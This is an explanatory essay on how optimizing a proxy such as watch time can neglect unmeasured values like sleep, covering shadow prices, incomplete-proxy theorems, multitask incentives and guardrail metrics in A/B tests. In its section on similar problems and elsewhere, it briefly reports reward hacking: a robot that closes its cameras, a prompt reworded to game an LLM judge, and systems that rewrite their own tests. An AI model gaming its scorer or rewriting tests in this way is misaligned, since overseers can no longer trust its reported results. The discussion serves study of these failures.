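# Detecting when an unmeasured value becomes the binding constraint during optimization

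## What a binding constraint is, and how a value nobody measures can become one

Optimization means adjusting a system step by step to raise a score. The score is nearly always a stand-in for what people care about, because they can easily measure only a few of those things. A company or a training process therefore improves those few and neglects the rest. At first the neglect may do almost no harm. Later, a little more effort on one of the neglected things can come to matter more than the same effort on anything in the score. That neglected thing has then become the binding constraint, and the practical problem is noticing this when nobody is measuring it.

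When engineers tune a video feed to raise watch time, the total hours people spend watching, viewers benefit at first. YouTube's search results and suggestions, for example, used to reward videos that attracted clicks. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explained the switch to favouring videos that people actually watch over ones they click on and abandon. Viewers who get fewer misleading thumbnails and more videos worth finishing are better off, and watch time rises too. But the hours in an evening are limited. Once the feed has found the good videos, further viewing has to take time from something else, such as sleep, or reduce viewers' trust, if the feed keeps them watching videos they later regret. Watch time rises both before and after this point, so a chart of it looks the same in both periods.

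People disagree about whether real feeds have passed that point. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the European Commission reached a preliminary view in February 2026 that TikTok's infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A second preliminary finding followed in November, against the "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. Officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). TikTok can still contest that finding. Even a final ruling that the feed does harm would not identify the point at which more viewing stopped being worth what it displaced.

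### One night, ten hours

Watch time in this case is a proxy, the measured score that a system is optimized for in place of what people want. Sleep and trust are unmeasured values, things people care about that have no weight in the proxy and that nobody tracks when making decisions. Welfare is everything the viewers care about, taken together. The marginal welfare of one value is the change in welfare from a small change in that value, with the other values held fixed.

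The last ingredient is a resource limit. Without one, the feed could raise watch time forever without reducing sleep. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes finite resources, in the form of effort or computation, one of the axioms of its model of AI training. For a feed, the limited resource is mostly the viewer's time and attention.

Suppose a viewer has ten hours, from nine in the evening to seven in the morning, to split between video and sleep. Suppose also that the viewer's welfare is ln(hours watched) + 4 ln(hours slept), where ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal welfare of watching is 1 divided by the hours watched, and that of sleep is 4 divided by the hours slept.

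| Hours watched | Hours slept | Marginal welfare of watching | Marginal welfare of sleep | Effect of one more hour of video on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.57 | −0.33 |

The proxy gains exactly one hour on every row. Welfare peaks at two hours of video and then falls, faster each time.

The crossing has two main causes. Returns on the measured value diminish, so the tenth-best video of the night adds less than the best one did. The unmeasured value also grows scarcer, so losing an hour of sleep hurts more at seven hours than at nine. Often, extra viewing also gets harder to win and each additional minute uses up more of the viewer's attention or patience, which hastens the crossing. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true objective falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021),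 in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, trace it to the same two causes, falling marginal utility or rising opportunity cost, and combine them in a ratio called sensitivity, which is marginal welfare divided by marginal resource cost.

This is also why a good track record offers little reassurance. When people watch one hour of video, ignoring sleep is harmless, and an honest reviewer would correctly conclude that the feed had made them better off. That conclusion wouldn't show that ignoring sleep stays harmless when people watch for longer.

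### Floors and shadow prices

Now suppose a cautious product team adds a rule: maximize watch time, but leave viewers at least seven hours of sleep. The general form of such a problem is

maximize f(x) subject to g(x) ≥ b

where x is whatever the optimizer controls, f is the score, g(x) is the level of the protected value and b is its floor. The standard method attaches a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and works with the combined expression

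L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ(g(x) − b)

so that dropping below the floor costs something, at rate λ. At the solution, the multiplier λ\* equals the rate at which the best achievable score would rise if the team lowered the floor slightly. Economists call it the shadow price. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* introduce the name through a firm that makes goods, where the multiplier on a scarce input is what a little more of it would be worth to the firm.

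With a seven-hour floor, the feed in the example can take only three hours of the night. Lowering the floor by a minute gives the feed another minute, so the shadow price is one hour of viewing per hour of sleep. If the floor were instead four hours, and viewers got bored after five hours of video whatever the feed did, they would sleep for five hours. That is an hour more than the floor requires, so lowering it slightly would gain the feed nothing and its shadow price would be zero.

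This either-or is complementary slackness:

λ\*(g(x\*) − b) = 0

If the solution is above the floor, the floor's Lagrange multiplier is zero, so a positive multiplier means the solution sits exactly on the floor. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* states this rule for minimization with "at most" constraints, and flipping the signs gives the version here. The rule requires strong duality, which usually holds for convex problems (here, f and g both concave). The multiplier describes only small changes in the floor. Raising the floor by a whole hour lowers the score by at least as much as the multiplier predicts, and possibly by much more.

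Here λ\* is in units of the proxy, so it measures the watch time that the company forgoes by protecting sleep, not what the sleep is worth to the person losing it.

### Two meanings of "binding"

In optimization theory, a constraint binds when the solution reaches the limit it sets. The seven-hour rule binds at three hours of video. But in the table, sleep is worth as much as watching at two hours and worth more after that, an hour before the floor is reached. Sleep would still become worth more at the same point if the team had set the floor at six hours or had never thought of one.

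Development economists use "binding" in a sense closer to that overtaking. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) wrote *Growth Diagnostics* for governments that cannot fix everything at once. In their model, each distortion in an economy (a tax, a missing market, a borrowing restriction) has its own multiplier, equal to the direct welfare gain from reducing that distortion a little. They advise governments to target first the distortion with the largest multiplier, which they call the most binding constraint. This need not be the largest distortion. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing may do almost no damage in a country where firms see little worth investing in. Identifying the most binding constraint also always requires comparing constraints. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, insist that looking at schooling alone cannot settle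 whether it is the most binding one.

From here on, "binding constraint" means the value whose improvement would raise welfare most per unit of resource. "Floor" refers to the older sense of the term.

On this definition, a clear binding constraint is a sign that effort is misallocated. In Wang and Huang's equations, when a budget is split in the best possible way, the last unit of effort yields the same welfare in every dimension that receives any effort. Wang and Huang also show that a system driven partly by its score puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than the best split would, or at most the same amount.

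The definition also implies that a warning can sometimes come before total welfare falls. Suppose the score tracks a single value and the optimizer wastes nothing, so that every hour it takes from sleep or friends becomes an hour of viewing. Total welfare can fall only if at least one of the displaced uses was worth more than the viewing that replaced it. So some unmeasured value must overtake the measured one before welfare starts to fall, or at the same moment. In the two-value table, both happen at the same moment. With several neglected values, welfare can keep rising after the first one overtakes viewing. For example, sleep may already be worth more than another video, but the optimizer may also be taking hours from channel-surfing, which is worth much less. An early warning is possible during this period, though the period may be short.

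### Problems that look similar

Suppose the feed's owners do track sleep, but with a survey question that half the users misread, or they give it a tenth of the weight it deserves. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, counts both omitted requirements and badly assessed ones as proxy error. The two are formally similar, since an omitted value is one with a weight of zero, and Wang and Huang find that a measured dimension with too low a weight also gets too little effort. But an analyst who suspects that a sleep metric is bad can audit it. Without a metric there is nothing to audit, and the analyst may never think of sleep at all.

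A scoring bug is a different problem, because better scoring would fix it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats the standard example from earlier work by Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess and so closes its cameras. Wahi gives a real case from a production system that used one language model to judge another's work. A revised prompt raised the pass rate for well-argued rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but precision at finding defects did not change. Better scoring would not help with the video feed, where the viewer's three hours of watching were already measured accurately.

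The literature doesn't always distinguish reward hacking from the neglect of an unmeasured value. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use "reward hacking" for any case in which optimization raises the proxy while degrading the true objective, which would include a neglected value. Their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, covers cases from padded answers to systems that rewrite their own tests. The distinction is still useful for detection because a rewritten test, unlike lost sleep, leaves evidence in the code or the logs.

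An unmeasured value can become the binding constraint without any change in what people want. The weights in the table, 1 for watching and 4 for sleep, are the same on every row, and only the quantities change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also hold the human's utility function fixed. A feed may also change people's tastes, which raises the harder question of whether their earlier or later preferences should count. Changed tastes and changed quantities are hard to tell apart from outside. A user who starts asking for calmer videos may have new tastes, or may have the same tastes and too little sleep.

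Omitted values, bad measurements and scoring bugs all fall under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control, and Marilyn Strathern later gave the point its general wording.

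Goodhart's law is nearly useless as a warning because it gives no way to tell when a proxy will fail. It also isn't always true, since optimizing an imperfect proxy can be harmless. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong everywhere but still ranks every option correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, under strong optimization, a proxy can stay useful, stop helping, or become harmful, depending on how often its error takes extreme values compared with the true goal.

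### Reading a price that nobody quotes

We could calculate the shadow price of sleep under the seven-hour rule because the rule made sleep part of the problem. Without the rule, there is no g, b or λ, and the optimizer's calculations include no penalty for losing sleep, however scarce it becomes. The welfare formula behind the table would give the right shadow price, but nobody has that formula in a real case. So anyone who wants the shadow price of an unmeasured value has to infer it from traces.

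Growth economists have long had a similar problem. The abstract of *Growth Diagnostics for a Resource-Rich Transition Economy*, a study of Mongolia, recommends their method for cases where missing data make it impossible to estimate shadow prices. The method looks for behaviour that a binding constraint would cause. According to the Growth Lab's summary, such a constraint is usually in short supply and therefore high in price. Hausmann and colleagues compare Brazil and El Salvador, which both saved little and grew slowly. If a shortage of savings were holding a country back, borrowers there should be paying high interest rates. Brazil's real overnight interest rate was above 30% in 1998. Banks in El Salvador had more money than local borrowers wanted and were lending to firms in neighbouring countries, and a surge in remittances produced no discernible rise in investment. Low savings were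 therefore a binding constraint in Brazil but not in El Salvador.

The Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, then fell into a banking crisis in 2002. The same authors suggest that the shadow prices of other constraints, including weak institutions, rose as the economy grew, until one of these constraints may have become binding. The video feed follows the same pattern. However, they made this diagnosis after the crash, which is much easier than giving a warning before it.

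Those economists could also look at interest rates and wages, whereas no market sets a price for a viewer's trust. The evidence that a value is being neglected is weaker. People delete the app, complain, or install software to lock themselves out of it, but each of these has other possible causes and may come late. The evidence that companies and researchers have tried to use includes guardrail metrics (measures that a short experiment must not harm), groups of users kept off a change for months or years, surveys, independent measures compared with the optimized score, laboratory reward models, the corrections people make to a system's behaviour, and the record of chat assistants already in use.

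## When an omitted value starts to dominate: the mathematical models

The ten-hour night example had only two values and a formula for what each was worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a more general model, with any number of values and almost any formula, to work out when neglecting a value must become harmful and what a designer could do about it. An early-warning method would have to estimate sensitivity, the quantity they use to choose a proxy, though their paper isn't about detection.

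### The model

The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers called attributes. Each attribute measures something people care about, and welfare, U(s), rises with each one. C(s) measures the resources a state uses, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

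The designer can't write down all of U, so they give the optimizer a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The optimizer then changes the state until the proxy is as high as it can go. It may take any path on which every state is possible.

By Theorem 1, if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. To prove this, suppose the process has settled while some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute a little leaves the proxy unchanged but frees some resources, which the optimizer can use to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy, so the process had not settled.

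Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this isn't surprising and that the end state may not even be bad. If people care only slightly about the omitted things, depleting them could be the right choice. Whether it is depends on how much those things are worth as they decrease.

### A feed with four values

Their example is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality (such as meaningful interactions), content diversity and the community's well-being. Welfare is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

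Suppose the feed starts as a chronological list, with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100, so the budget is fully used. If the optimizer then raises revenue and quality to x each, and diversity and well-being share the loss equally, those two each fall to √(50 − x²).

Sensitivity is the ratio of marginal welfare to marginal resource cost, (∂U/∂s)/(∂C/∂s). In the feed, a small increase in any attribute adds the same amount to welfare, but the resource cost of that increase is proportional to the attribute's current level. Sensitivity is therefore 1/(2s), so scarcer attributes are more sensitive.

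| Revenue and quality, each (x) | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Welfare | Sensitivity of revenue and quality | Sensitivity of diversity and well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 2 | 16.0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 10 | 20.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 14 | 16.0 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The sensitivities are equal when x = √(50 − x²), or x = 5. Moving resources from diversity to revenue raises welfare until that point and lowers it afterwards. By x = 7, welfare is back at its starting level, though the proxy is at seven times its starting value. If the optimizer continues to the limit, diversity and well-being reach zero and welfare ends at about 14.1, lower than it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that welfare eventually drops below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the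 proxy contains.

### Why a fall in welfare is a late warning

If the feed's owners could measure total welfare directly, they would see 19.91 at x = 4.5, 20 at x = 5 and 19.89 at x = 5.5. Over that range, the proxy rises by 22%, while welfare ends within about 0.1% of its starting value. The sensitivity of the omitted attributes rises from 0.83 to 1.24 times that of the measured ones.

Any smooth peak behaves like this, because the slope at the top is zero. If h is how far x has gone past the crossing, then for small h

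welfare ≈ 20 − 0.4h²

ratio of sensitivities (omitted to measured) ≈ 1 + 0.4h

When h is small, h² is much smaller, so owners who watch for a fall in welfare detect the problem late. Those who can detect a 1% fall notice it at about x = 5.7, when the omitted attributes are already worth a third more per unit of resource than the measured ones. Those who can detect only a 5% fall notice it at about x = 6.3, when the omitted attributes are worth twice as much. Measuring welfare ten times more precisely moves detection only about three times closer to the crossing, whereas the same improvement in measuring the ratio would move it ten times closer.

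The owners could in principle get a timely warning by watching the welfare curve flatten, since its slope, 2 × (1 − ratio), carries the same information as the ratio. But a slope is much harder to estimate from noisy readings than a level.

In the table, the sensitivity of revenue and quality drops to a fifth of its starting value between x = 1 and x = 5, while that of diversity and well-being rises by only 40%. Most of the gap therefore closes on the measured side, where the owners have data, though the split would be different for a feed that started elsewhere. Even without knowing anything about the community's well-being, the owners could notice that each further gain in revenue was using up more of their users' attention. They would then know that the margin was shrinking, though not when the crossing had happened.

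### Does the turn have to come?

An omitted value does not always come to dominate. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a world with two goods, x and y, that use up the same resources, where y is worth twice as much as x at every level. An optimizer that scores only y will reduce x to its minimum, which also maximizes welfare. Welfare's sensitivity to each good is constant, so its sensitivity to x never overtakes its sensitivity to y.

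Theorem 2 gives a condition, compactness, that rules out this kind of escape. For any level of welfare, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least that much welfare must be closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction either violates the resource constraint or pushes welfare below that level. The condition fails in Neth's two-good world because, leaving aside any minimum level of x, one can keep trading x for y forever without welfare falling.

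Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that compactness holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy will push welfare below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Three conditions together are enough to guarantee compactness: welfare and cost are sums of separate terms for each attribute, no attribute's marginal cost approaches zero, and each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

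Neth objects to the proviso about falling far enough. Suppose welfare is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither good can go below zero. Optimizing x alone from the point (2, 2) raises welfare from 4 to about 4.25, because y can only fall to zero. From (3, 3), the same optimization lowers welfare from 6 to about 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether a particular optimizer will do harm. Neth also points out that compactness rules out any welfare function with a worst possible level, although proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

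Both objections seem right, and Neth's replacement is easier to apply. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If both conditions hold, Theorem 1 implies that optimization will end up worse than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that rewards researchers for the number of papers they publish. Having many more papers may make up for a small loss of significance in each, but no number of papers makes up for every paper being as insignificant as possible.

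The four-value feed doesn't meet this condition at the start. With well-being at zero and the other three attributes at about 5.8 each, welfare would be 17.3, which beats the initial 16. At the crossing, where welfare is 20, the feed does meet it. (Full optimization still ends below 16 because it takes diversity down as well, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

These results describe where optimization ends. Predicting how fast it gets there would require further assumptions about the path it takes.

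The rise and fall can also occur without attributes and budgets. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who can convey only limited information about what they want, and an agent that optimizes a fixed objective built from that information. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe, and an agent with the right limit on its capability produces valuable outcomes. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone do serious harm.

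### Moving the proxy before it fails

The damage comes from keeping the proxy fixed, and Theorem 3 gives a way to update it. The designer builds the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities in the current state. Close enough to that state, any rise in the proxy is then also a rise in welfare, because each unit of resource moves from something people care less about at the margin to something they care more about.

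This guarantee holds only in a neighbourhood of the current state, because the sensitivities change as the state does. Proposition 4 therefore requires the designer to choose again before the system leaves that neighbourhood, so an optimizer that moves twice as fast needs reviews twice as often. Suppose the feed's owners review their proxy at x = 4 and find that it's still the right one. If the optimizer has reached x = 6 by the next review, it has already passed the crossing. Even a perfect measurement of welfare would show only a drop from 19.7 to 19.5, about 1%, which is easy to dismiss.

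Another version of the procedure reaches the best possible state. At each review, the designer builds the proxy from the most and least sensitive attributes and holds everything else constant. Holding all the omitted attributes constant from the start would also prevent overoptimization, but it would achieve nothing in the feed example, because fixing diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no budget for raising revenue and quality together.

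Neth replies that choosing attributes by sensitivity requires measuring every attribute and its effect on welfare, and that anyone who could do this would have little need for a proxy. This objection to the procedure is hard to answer, but it has less force against using sensitivity as an alarm. For that, the owners would only need to know whether some omitted value is now worth more, per unit of resource, than the least valuable thing in the proxy. A rough comparison might be enough, long before anyone could write down U.

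Neth also considers a more modest plan: optimize until things start getting worse, then stop. Neth concedes that it may be hard to know when that is. Harm can be delayed, and welfare can fall for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. Even an immediate effect with a single cause is almost invisible at first, because welfare is nearly flat around its peak.

### A good correlation beforehand proves little

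*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations encountered by an ordinary starting policy, such as typical human driving. It defines reward hacking as what occurs when optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than the starting policy did.

A proxy can correlate strongly by this standard and still pick the worst option. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of a language model with three possible answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the raters happened to like.

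| Answer | Frequency before optimization | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, reward and acceptability are highly correlated, at about 0.88. But C, the worst answer, has the highest reward, and it is so rare that it barely affects the correlation. A fully optimized model gives C every time, which lowers average acceptability from 0.743 to 0.4.

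In between, average acceptability rises and then falls, in a pattern much like the feed's. Training in Gans's model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimization. As λ shrinks, B disappears first because its reward is far below the others', and average acceptability climbs to about 0.86. C's tiny advantage over A begins to matter only later, and acceptability then falls. Experiments on learned reward models have produced the same rise and fall.

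By the time C is common, A and C are almost the only answers left, and the worse of the two has the higher reward, so the correlation has fallen from 0.88 to nearly −1. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a similar reversal in its worst case, where the correlation among the highest-scoring options turns negative under strong selection. Checking the proxy on the starting system's outputs therefore can't establish that it is reliable for the optimized system. Evaluators need to repeat the check on the optimized system's outputs and examine the highest-scoring ones most closely.

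### The same problem with employees

Economists have studied a version of this problem with workers instead of software. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

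In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. The best strength of reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the benefit to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. (Noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk weaken the reward further.) When the displaced effort is worth as much as the effort that replaces it, the best reward is zero. Past that point, the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. This is essentially the comparison of sensitivities again, with a worker's effort as the scarce resource.

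The constant k can also be negative. If drilling basic skills made reasoning easier to teach, rewarding test scores would increase both, and the employer should reward test scores more strongly. An omitted value that benefits from the measured one in this way may need no protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this case because all its attributes compete for the same resources.

When effort moves freely between tasks, even a weak incentive can do great damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of that care. The contractor will put in a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it's divided between tasks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, shifts all of that work to finishing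 on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

Fast-food chains seem to fit the theory. Franchise owners kept at least 90% of sales and also gained or lost with the long-term value of the store. Managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, a strong sales incentive would have led these managers to neglect the value of a store they didn't own.

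Their remedy is weaker optimization, which works because the employer already knows that the unmeasured task matters. A homeowner who had never thought about attention to detail would see no reason to withhold the bonus.

### What the models take for granted

All of these models start from a list of everything people care about. In practice nobody has such a list, and even having one wouldn't be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In one example, a restaurant agent accurately tracks how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are, and its score rises with each. The score can still be highest when the agent has sacrificed satisfaction completely. The paper proves that such proxies exist but doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce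 one.

In the feed example, giving the missing attributes a small weight helps only a little. If the designers add diversity and well-being to the proxy at a tenth of the weight of revenue and quality, full optimization ends with welfare at 15.5. This is higher than the 14.1 they would get by leaving the two attributes out, but still lower than the welfare of the chronological list they started with.

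The models also assume one person with fixed preferences. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list uncertainty about preferences, the limits of human rationality and combining many people's preferences as future work. These issues affect when the crossing comes. For a user who cares twice as much about diversity and well-being as the table assumes, it comes at about x = 3.2 instead of 5. At x = 4, the feed would be past the crossing for that user but not for others, and an average over users could hide this. If users came to care more about diversity and well-being over time, the crossing could happen without any change in the feed.

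Theorem 3 also assumes that the optimizer wastes nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without this assumption, the designer's safest choice is to switch the system off at once, because it might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. Milder waste can still make an alarm based on the crossing go off too late. At x = 3, revenue and quality are worth about 2.1 times as much per unit of resource as diversity and well-being. If the optimizer takes more than about 2.1 units of resource from the omitted attributes for every unit it puts to use, it is already reducing welfare, well before the sensitivities cross.

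Some omitted values have detectable effects even if nobody has thought of them. If the feed's owners know the total budget and see revenue and quality at 5 each, they can work out that everything else now gets half the budget, down from 98% at the start. They don't know what has shrunk or whether anyone misses it, but they have a reason to find out.

A value can also leave no trace in complaints, behaviour, spending or anything else that anyone observes. If two communities have identical records but people in only one are losing something they care about, an alarm based on those records will go off in both communities or in neither. No method can therefore detect the loss from those records. Somebody has to suspect it for other reasons and start observing something new.

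## Guardrail and counter-metrics in short experiments

Most companies with a large website or app measure far more than the score they are trying to raise. Before launching a change, they test it on some users, often for a week or two, and compare them with other users on as many as several hundred metrics. If the change damages something the score doesn't measure, this comparison is usually their first chance to notice.

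In a randomized online experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly splits its users between a control group, which keeps the existing product, and a treatment group, which gets the same product with one change. Users stay in their group on every visit. Holidays, news and competitors affect both groups alike, so a difference between them too large to be chance should come from the change.

To decide whether a change succeeded, a company needs a score agreed on beforehand, which experimenters call the overall evaluation criterion. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, the criterion must be measurable during the experiment, and the company must believe that it drives long-term goals. Revenue alone would be a bad criterion for a search engine, which could raise revenue by filling its pages with ads. For Bing, Microsoft weighs revenue against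 measures of user experience.

The overall criterion is a proxy, with all the weaknesses of one, so Microsoft's teams surround it with other metrics. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, divide them by their use:

| Type of metric | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Checking that the experiment ran properly | Ratio of treatment users to control users |
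| Overall evaluation criterion | Deciding whether the change succeeded | A composite of usage and satisfaction measures |
| Guardrail | Checking that the change did no serious harm elsewhere | Time a page takes to load |
| Local feature and diagnostic | Explaining why the overall criterion moved | Clicks on one part of a page |

Analysts check data quality first because errors in the data can make the other results meaningless. In one experiment on Microsoft's MSN home page, links opened in a new browser tab for the treatment group, and the home page's average loading time rose by 8.32%, although the page itself had not become slower. Users in the control group often returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. Users in the treatment group still had the page open in the old tab, so these fast reloads were missing from their average.

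### Grove's paired indicators

A guardrail like page load time is useful in almost any experiment, whereas a team chooses a counter-metric for a particular target, because it tends to worsen when people pursue that target badly. The idea is older than the web. Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, recommended "pairing indicators" in his management book *High Output Management*. In a passage that the Leadership Library reproduces, Grove warns that managers who start measuring inventory closely will tend to cut it. This is good up to a point, but stocks can become so lean that any rise in demand causes a shortage, so he advises managers to monitor shortages too. He also recommends pairing measures of how much office work gets done with measures of its quality.

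The distinction between the terms has since weakened, and PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* treats "counter metrics" as another name for guardrails. One of its examples would fit Grove's definition. A team at Airbnb tried leaving a property's house rules off the checkout page. Bookings rose but review ratings fell, presumably because some guests arrived without having seen the rules.

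Grove's method works when someone can guess how a target will go wrong. The link between inventory and shortages is obvious, but an accident at Bing revealed a less obvious one.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had made its share of all search queries and its revenue per search two of their top long-term goals, so by those measures the bug looked like a great success. Users were searching again because their first attempt had failed, and they were clicking on ads because the ads looked better next to the poor results.

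Revenue alone could not distinguish this from a real improvement. Also in 2012, Bing tested longer ad headlines. Revenue rose so much that it triggered an automatic alert for a likely bug, but the 12% gain was real, and key user-experience measures showed no significant harm.

Kohavi and colleagues found the flaw in the query count by splitting it into parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

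A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. In an experiment, the random split fixes the number of users, so only the other two parts, queries per session and sessions per user, are informative. More queries per session may just mean that people are struggling. More sessions per user is a better sign, since satisfied users come back. The paper therefore recommends sessions per user as the key metric to increase, and Bing made it a main component of its overall criterion.

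The paper doesn't report how sessions per user changed during the bug, so it doesn't establish that this metric would have revealed the problem at the time. A rise in total queries could have hidden a drop in sessions per user. If sessions per user had fallen by 2% while queries per session rose by 12%, total queries would still have risen by about 10%.

Linden (2012), a former Amazon engineer, recalls that pop-up ads won their A/B tests at Amazon and stayed on the site for months. The company removed them only after it could show that they were hurting long-term customer happiness and revenue.

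### Testing a guardrail

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rules Spotify uses. In one example, a team wants people to play more music and uses minutes of podcast listening as a guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts.

The team first chooses a tolerance, δ, the largest loss it would accept, say 0.5% of podcast listening. The tolerance depends on how much listening the team would give up for the benefits of the change, so the team can't derive it from statistics.

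In an ordinary test, the team assumes that the change has no effect and looks for evidence against that assumption. A small, noisy experiment will rarely provide any, so a harmful change can pass because the team collected too little data. In a non-inferiority test, the team instead assumes that the change lowers the guardrail metric by at least 0.5%, and the change passes only if the data rule this out. The team subtracts a margin of error from the estimated effect and checks that the result is still above −0.5%.

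The team also has to work out in advance how many users it needs. The number in each group is

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the metric, a measure of how much it varies between users. The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the risks the team will accept. If a change that costs exactly 0.5% should pass only 5% of the time, z_α is 1.645. If a harmless change should pass 80% of the time, z_β is 0.842. (This 80% is the test's power.)

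Suppose σ is as large as the average, though real listening data probably vary more. Then σ/δ is 200 and n is about 495,000 users per group. With that many users, the change passes if its estimated effect is above about −0.17%. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance, so a tolerance of 1% would need 124,000 users per group, but 0.1% would need 12.4 million.

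Even very large companies can have too few users in an experiment to detect small losses. According to *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), 60% of LinkedIn's experiments affected fewer than 10% of active users, and showing a change to 10% of users for two weeks isn't enough to detect a 1% drop in revenue. Running an experiment for longer doesn't always help. Kohavi and colleagues found that the uncertainty in sessions per user hardly shrank over a month, because differences between users grew faster than the average did.

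Teams therefore often fall back on a weaker rule and launch if the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) includes zero. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) points out that this rewards bad experiments. Suppose the estimated effect is −1.5% with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1%. The 95% interval runs from about −3.5% to +0.5%, so the change passes. A much larger experiment that finds a trivial loss of 0.05%, with a standard error of 0.02%, fails because its interval excludes zero.

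Alcain and colleagues propose using expected loss instead, which is the chance that a change is harmful multiplied by the average harm if it is. This comes to about 1.5% in the first case and 0.05% in the second, which puts the two in a sensible order. They checked the measure against 17 past decisions by an expert committee. Blocking any change with an expected loss above 1% reproduced all 14 launches and all three refusals, but they had chosen that threshold using the same decisions. When they held out each case in turn, the method missed one refusal. A simpler score, the probability of any harm, did equally well.

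### Direction and sensitivity

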